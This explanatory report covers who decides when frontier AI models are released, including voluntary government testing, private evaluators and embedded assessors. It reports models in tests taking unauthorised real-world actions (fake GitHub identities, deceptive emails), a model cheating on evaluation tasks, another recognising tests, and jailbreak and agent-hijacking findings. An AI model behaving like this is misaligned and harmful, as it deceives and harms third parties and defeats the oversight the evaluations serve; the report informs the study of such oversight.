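# Who should decide when a frontier AI model is released: voluntary pre-release access and regulatory auditing

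## What is a release decision, and who can have a say in it?

A release decision is the choice of whether an AI company makes a model available and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards (refusals, filters, account checks and other measures against misuse). The choice matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Few organisations can build one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that doing so costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms do it. These companies largely decide for themselves when a model is ready, and outsiders who test it before release can usually do so because the company agreed.

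There is no agreed standard for how close to the best models a model must be to count as frontier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include models up to one year behind the best performance on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model can stop qualifying as newer ones improve. Some legislators have preferred to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, in part because it worked through problems at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite this as a reason to regulate companies instead, for instance those that spend more than a set amount a year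 on AI research. Such rules would also cover models that the companies never sell, and regulators would not have to identify each covered model before its release.

### The stages of release

Companies tend to widen access in steps. A new model starts in internal use by the company's own staff. The company may then let trusted partner organisations use a restricted model before general release. Paid access opens the model to subscribers and to businesses whose software sends it requests through an API, while the model stays on machines the company controls. With general availability, anyone can sign up. The last step is to publish the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A company can skip steps or stop at any of them.

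The same model can also be at two stages of release at once. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began giving a preview of a model named Mythos to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products, launched on 9 June, that share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November Anthropic had widened access to the less restricted version, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it, according to the company's *Introducing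 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone who wants a say in such a release therefore has to ask about the safeguards and the users as well as the model.

Internal use is easy to overlook because the model hasn't been released in the ordinary sense. But Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if no outsider ever uses it, and Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing, notes that companies use models internally and try them out on a small scale before launch, and that thieves could take a model during that time. A check done only just before launch may therefore come too late for some of the risks.

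A company can change its mind about a release at any stage up to and including general availability. It can narrow access, tighten safeguards, fix a flaw for every user at once or withdraw the model. This doesn't undo what people have already done with the model, but it stops them doing more.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing a model's weights as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Sites that host models can take copies down, which deters casual users. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that anyone who kept a copy can pass it on, and that the developer cannot make users install a correction. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight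 models, conclude that the capability level that triggers a warning in pre-release tests should be lower for open models than for closed ones.

They also list independent scrutiny among the benefits of openness, because researchers can examine the model itself without asking the developer's permission. But by the time the public has this access, a bad finding can no longer lead to a withdrawal. Theft of the weights would have the same effect without anyone having decided on a release, although according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025.

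### Evaluation, audit and approval

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The company's own staff, a government institute or a private firm can run one. A finding, for example that the model can break into a certain kind of software, does not by itself oblige anyone to act, but it can still change a release. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that found safety problems which the developers then dealt with before launch.

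An audit examines the company as well as the model. Independent auditors check the company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. For example, if a company states that only a handful of employees can copy its weights, an auditor has to check the access records, because questioning the model can't confirm the claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two infeasible for now. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An unfavorable audit opinion may expose the company to fines, lawsuits or higher insurance premiums, but it blocks a release only where a law or contract gives it that effect.

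Under approval regulation, a public authority decides whether a model can be released. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes this system for frontier AI. Under its definition, a firm cannot legally market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs this way, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. An AI regulator would draw on evaluations, and perhaps audits, and could keep a model off the market by refusing approval. This system is also called licensing or preclearance. *Frontier AI Regulation* distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, which would involve the regulator before training is complete.

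### What a tester can see

How much testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. The most limited access is to the public product after release, which is too late to inform the decision to release it. Safeguards also make the model's abilities harder to assess. If the model declines to explain how to make a toxin, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. Limits on the number of queries can also leave too few results for sound statistics.

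A company can instead give testers early access to a version without safeguards. One such version, called "helpful-only", has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The company can also switch off its filters. Testers then get a better idea of the worst a user could get from the model with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. They still work only with inputs and outputs, which is called black-box access, and may miss an ability that the right prompt would have brought out.

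With grey-box access, a tester also sees some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and may be able to train the model further to draw out hidden abilities. With white-box access, the tester can see all of the internal calculations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, because it allows methods that can uncover dangerous behaviour which questions and answers miss.

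Only access to a company's documents and staff can show an auditor how the company reached its release decision. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to such contextual information "outside-the-box" access and counts it, alongside white-box access, as key to a rigorous audit. The information can include summaries of the training data and the results of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, approval emails and interviews with employees.

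How much time evaluators get also matters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but it leaves little chance to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

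Companies have real reasons to limit outside testers' access. A tester with deep access could work out trade secrets or leak the details of a safeguard, and a malicious one could use an unrestricted model to mount an attack. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with non-disclosure agreements, on-site work and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. Some of the technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

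### Five arrangements, from least to most compulsory

| Arrangement | Who holds the information | Who holds the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | The company, which publishes what it likes | The company |
| Voluntary outside testing | The company, and testers as far as it agrees | The company |
| Mandatory disclosure | The company, and the public or government for whatever the law lists | The company |
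| Mandatory testing or audit without a veto | The company, and an outside body with a right of access | The company, which may face penalties or bad publicity |
| Approval before release | The company, and an authority that it has to convince | The public authority |

A company acting alone can still follow rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Companies can also bind themselves jointly, as several did in October 2026 when they and the White House published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Under self-regulation, the company writes the rules,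 judges whether it has met them and can rewrite them.

CAISI and AISI both test frontier models by agreement with the companies, and private evaluators do similar work by invitation. Outsiders learn things from this voluntary testing that they could not have learned from the finished product, but Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. It can also be hard to tell how voluntary the testing is, because a company that needs a government's goodwill may not feel free to decline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework. Days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed whether it was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions.

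Under mandatory disclosure, the law decides what a company must reveal. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the leading American example. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks a robust requirement for third-party checks, and quotes a report on AI policy written for California: "Transparency alone is insufficient". Disclosure makes false statements riskier for a company, but the company can still release a model it has honestly described as dangerous unless another rule forbids it.

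Under mandatory testing or auditing, a company must have its model examined but still decides whether to release it. Similarly, a listed company must open its books to a financial auditor, who can refuse to endorse the accounts but cannot run the business. Institutions for testing and auditing AI are only now taking shape. In early September, *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that California had passed a law creating a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test frontier models before release. Such a framework counts as mandatory testing only if companies have to use it.

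Under an approval regime, a company may not release a model until the authority agrees, whereas under the other four arrangements it may do so unless something stops it. The company still has a veto, since nobody can force it to release a model. Supporters often appeal to the history of medicines. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American drug firm cleared a new liquid medicine in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. The parallel is imperfect because toxicity is easier to test for than most of what worries people about AI. Publishing a model's weights is also harder to undo than selling a medicine, since inspectors could collect the remaining bottles but nobody can recall published weights.

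### Seeing a model and stopping it

A government can have early knowledge of a model without power over its release, or the reverse, although the two appear to grow together across the five arrangements. A US executive order of June 2026 offers national security agencies early access to the most cyber-capable models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Later that month, the US government stopped a release by Anthropic without any statutory process for examining a model first. The FDA, too, once had more authority than information. The 1938 law gave it 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug but barred it from running or checking tests of whether drugs worked.

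Deciding who has a say in a release means allocating both the right to examine a frontier model beforehand and the power to hold it back. The company knows the model best, but it also stands to gain from the launch. *Certified Safe* stresses that the risks fall on large numbers of people while the rewards go mostly to developers and users, which is a reason to let someone other than the company decide. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of the government's "dearth of technical expertise", and an official who cannot interpret the test results is poorly placed to overrule the people who built the model. The central question is whether any public body can know enough about a model to be trusted with the power to stop it and, if none does, whether companies can be trusted with that power.

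## What do companies give government testers under voluntary agreements?

Companies that have agreements with CAISI and AISI often give them versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, and get the test results in return.

### From pledges to signed agreements

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. They did not promise to give a government access to the models, and neither the US nor the UK yet had an institute to test them. Both countries announced institutes that November, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England where several developers backed government testing of their next models. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test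 a model before release.

The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

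Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented CAISI's new name as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Even so, CAISI now tests mostly for national security risks. NIST also expects the agreements to help the government clearly understand "the state of international AI competition". A company that submits a model therefore helps officials judge both whether the model is dangerous and how far ahead of its rivals the country is.

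### How a test runs

No law obliges the company to submit anything, so a test starts when the company tells the institute that a model is coming. The two then agree on when the testers will get it and what they will look for.

The company then supplies one or more versions of the model. NIST says that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. If the company also supplies a version with its safeguards intact, testers can measure how hard it is for a user to access the model's abilities.

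Some companies share much more. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given both institutes prototypes of its safeguards, in configurations ranging from no protection to full protection. It also shared design documents and known weaknesses. OpenAI said the same month that it had let AISI read the reasoning of an automated misuse monitor, which made the monitor's flaws easier to find.

The risks examined depend on the model and on what the institute can test. When the two institutes jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. CAISI can also bring in evaluators from elsewhere in government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies.

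Some of this work must be done in secret. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct, for example, a tester may have to compare it with information that the company's staff are not allowed to see. The agreements support testing in classified environments for such cases. But the company may then get a warning without the evidence behind it, which makes the warning harder to check or act on.

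Finally, the testers report their findings to the company. NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to change the model, strengthen a filter, delay the launch or carry on as planned. Publishing the results is a separate decision, and most stay private.

### What the tests have found

The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the few with a detailed public report. The American testers gave the model 40 publicly available hacking exercises, and it solved 32.5%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. They also tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, and the institutes published their report about four weeks later. The capability result was reassuring at the time, but the safeguard result was not, and readers cannot tell from the report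 whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

A CAISI test in 2025 led to a clearer change. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other protections made these flaws harmless. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which hides instructions in text that the agent reads while working. About half the time, the combination let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

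CAISI's work with Anthropic revealed different weaknesses. Testers could get past the safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic patched both. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or retraining its filters.

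These improvements are real, and they came from access that the companies chose to give. But they are easy cases, because a company has strong reasons to fix a flaw that lets a criminal take over a customer's computer, particularly if the fix takes a day. It is less clear what the company would do if a competitor was about to launch and testers concluded that the company's own model needed three more months of work.

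AISI's July 2026 tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong and affected people outside the test. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off key classifiers, the filters that detect hacking attempts. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects, and sent deceptive emails.

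AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they should not be counted as 19 independent failures. The split between the models is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each made. Because the classifiers were off, the results show what the models may do without that protection, not what an ordinary customer would see. Researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

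In response, AISI is reportedly building new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. The episode gives companies a fair reason to be careful about whom they trust with an unprotected model. It also supports testing such models, since nobody had expected the behaviour and a test of the protected product might never have revealed it.

### What stays private

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or describe the results. CAISI has published only a few of its reports, so outsiders cannot tell how often it found serious problems or how often companies acted on them.

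One of the fullest public reports covers DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had no agreement with CAISI. In September 2025, CAISI published an assessment of DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI needed no permission to run the test, and publishing the results did not risk offending a partner.

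Security and trade secrets are good reasons to withhold some findings and to limit testers' access. But CAISI could still say, some months later, which models it had tested and whether it had recommended changes.

### What the agreements leave out

NIST's description of the agreements includes no requirement that companies submit every new model, give testers a minimum amount of time, or delay a launch until testing is finished. A company can receive a bad result and release the model the next day without breaking any term that NIST has made public, and it does not appear to have to explain its decision to anyone.

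Customers and competitors have no rights under these agreements. A hospital deciding whether to use a model can learn that CAISI tested it, if the company chooses to say so, but usually not what CAISI found. SecureWorld warns that a review that produces no findings anyone can act on "creates the appearance of oversight".

The tests also have gaps. SecureWorld describes CAISI's work as largely focused on software, but companies increasingly connect AI agents to building controls, industrial machinery and physical security systems. An agent that passes a test on an isolated computer could still do damage if someone tricks it into switching off an alarm.

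### Meta's position

*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing the New York Times, that in June the US government was pressing Meta, the owner of Facebook and developer of the Muse models, to accept reviews as the only holdout among the major American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted their latest models. SecureWorld was therefore wrong to write, when CAISI announced the May agreements, that every major American frontier lab now took part. Herald Corp's account of the same investigation added that officials had exchanged confidential emails with Meta about signing. The quotation in the headline of *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) suggested that a deal was close.

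Meta did let Apollo Research, a private evaluator, test Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* discloses that the model recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. A model that notices a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta's own follow-up found signs of an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and Meta judged that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta was willing to publish an unflattering finding, but it chose the tester and judged what the finding meant.

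Meta has since joined two other voluntary arrangements. In early August it attended a White House meeting where, according to Nolan, the companies present agreed to an unpublished framework for government review of frontier models before release. On 29 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an accord with President Trump and the heads of other AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that signatories agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them and create a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) noted that the accord's scope and enforcement were unclear on the day.

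Neither arrangement is a testing agreement with CAISI, and it is unclear whether Meta has signed one. An auditor whom Meta hires to check its controls would not give CAISI's specialists a copy of the next Muse model. The specialists could in principle get a copy through the August framework, but a company can decline to submit a model under that too.

### Who does the testing

The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, while the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. AISI used its funding to hire researchers from leading AI companies and universities, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Both sums are small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, but testing a model costs far less than building one.

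CAISI's position in government is also less secure. SecureWorld notes that it lacks permanent legal standing, so an administration could reshape or close it without asking Congress to repeal a law. Its leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become director, but held the job for only four days. White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him.

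His removal points to a difficulty for any public tester, which is that most people who know how to test a frontier model well learned to do it at one of the few companies that build them. Hiring these people invites suspicion of favouritism, but without them an institute may not understand the models it tests. Selling the shares resolves the financial conflict, but it doesn't remove friendships, professional loyalties or a government's hostility to a former employer.

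### Early access or guaranteed access

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that companies give testers early access because they trust the testers. An engineer who expects help with a weak filter will show them an unfinished version and explain where it often fails. If the same testers could block the launch, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve each document first. A legal duty would also have to specify in advance what a company must hand over, while NIST says CAISI's agreements leave room to respond as AI advances.

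The evidence fits this argument fairly well, since a simple duty to submit finished models would not have produced the prototypes and internal documents that Anthropic shared in 2025. More formal review may also push testing closer to launch. Nolan reports that under the August framework, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early versions. That makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

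Critics reply that companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily. Meta stayed outside the American agreements for at least 22 months after OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and the government's recourse was to send emails. Access may also depend on politics unrelated to a model's safety. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Anthropic kept working with CAISI, but another company might not give a model without its safeguards to a government that was punishing it. AISI's access is also vulnerable to pressure from a foreign government, since the US has reportedly asked companies to withhold models from AISI.

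The companies also have commercial motives for taking part. Ronald Lewis, head of cybersecurity governance at the security firm Black Duck, told SecureWorld that participation signals responsibility while "stimulating demand" for security products. The tests can still have value, since a company that wants a good reputation has a reason to fix what the testers find. But the reputation comes mostly from taking part, and while the results stay private, a company can benefit from it whether or not it fixes the problems.

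Trust seems to explain the quality of the access that cooperative companies give, but the critics are right that it offers no protection when a company stops cooperating. A legal minimum could provide that protection without ending voluntary sharing, if companies still found it worthwhile to share more than the law required. Nobody has tested whether they would. The voluntary record comes from companies that wanted to be tested, so it isn't evidence of how a reluctant company would behave under a legal duty.

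## How independent are private evaluators whom a company invites in?

Companies also invite private evaluators to test their models. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. It has tested models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. Until autumn 2026, private evaluators mostly worked from outside on a nearly finished model. Since then, some have worked inside the companies, where they can see far more, but they still need the company's permission.

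### Testing a nearly finished model

Under the older arrangement, an evaluator signed a non-disclosure agreement, got API access to a near-final model and had days or weeks to test it before launch (one week for Claude Sonnet 4). Some companies shared earlier versions too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given outside testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies saved during development) as well as launch candidates.

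METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a well-documented example. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, in human working hours, that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

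METR considered neither figure reliable. It still reached its main conclusion, that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's write-up. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had already said it did not mean to claim that it had audited anything.

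More time would probably have helped with the measurement, but testing a finished model cannot reveal every risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the risks of internal use and to the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo's example is the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo thinks a test of the final version could not have caught it.

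METR raised a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see. A later model that behaved better might have improved or might have learned to avoid detection, and METR says nobody can tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

Companies had begun to give some of this access before the autumn. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose,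 and METR wrote the public report.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to accept embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

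On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require the team to remove some sensitive information from its reports, but it can't veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

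A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a narrower assignment:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
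- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Unlike the other three evaluators' work, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it looks much like contract work. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI is keeping its promises will probably learn more from the other three.

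| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of the company's models and safety practices | A separate assignment for each assessor |
| Access | Close to an employee's, for six people | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Who pays | METR accepts no payment; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | METR and Transluce accept no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |
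| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
| Delaying or blocking a report | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic can withdraw access | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed lengths, and any extension needs OpenAI's agreement |
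| Say over release | None | None, but a board committee that can delay releases will get Transluce's full report |

METR refuses payment from the companies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies give it access to their models and free use of them, but no compensation. METR can afford to refuse payment because, by August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

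Under a different arrangement, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A large consulting firm can supply more staff than a nonprofit can, but it also has an interest in keeping Anthropic as a client.

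### Who can talk to whom

OpenAI limits assessors' contact with its employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked.

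OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the list. But an employee with a complaint may be reluctant to talk if the company has to know about the conversation first.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule is sensible because an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story, but its weakness is that the company under assessment does the confirming. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored a series of alarms. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report the allegation.

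Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but it will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

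Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has said that it has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit oversight. The campaign adds that little is known about when or why. A finding by Transluce could therefore delay a release, but the committee would make that decision, and the public might never learn the reason.

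### What the assessors have published

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the one major assessment it has published since its team moved into Anthropic, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

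The report could still harm Anthropic after the redactions. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without people, and some in the field responded by calling for new regulation. METR also had the right to say how much its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

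But readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but they can't check because it is redacted. The public still benefits from a second opinion from outside the company.

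METR had already shown that it would criticise a company that invited it in. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) wrote in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. OpenAI has tolerated criticism as well. In October METR published an account of how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring over three weeks.

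These cases are evidence against the suspicion that companies invite only evaluators who will flatter them. Like the government tests, though, they don't show how a company would respond to a finding that prevented a launch.

The new pilots at OpenAI have so far revealed more about evaluators' access than about the models. Transluce was not due to start until early December. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its assignment. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI was limiting the work to a single part of the training of a single model. Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

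Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe the conditions of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the agreement. The right makes it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow check as a thorough one, though it doesn't entitle Apollo to more access.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Like those supervisors, an assessor who spends months in the building can follow a decision as it develops and ask about it while people still remember the reasons, which a tester with a week of API access can't do.

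A bank examiner has legal authority that METR lacks. The bank can't refuse entry or replace the examiner after a bad report, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR can report a problem at Anthropic, but neither METR nor anyone it reports to can make Anthropic act. METR's one advantage is that it can publish its conclusions, while American bank examination reports are generally confidential.

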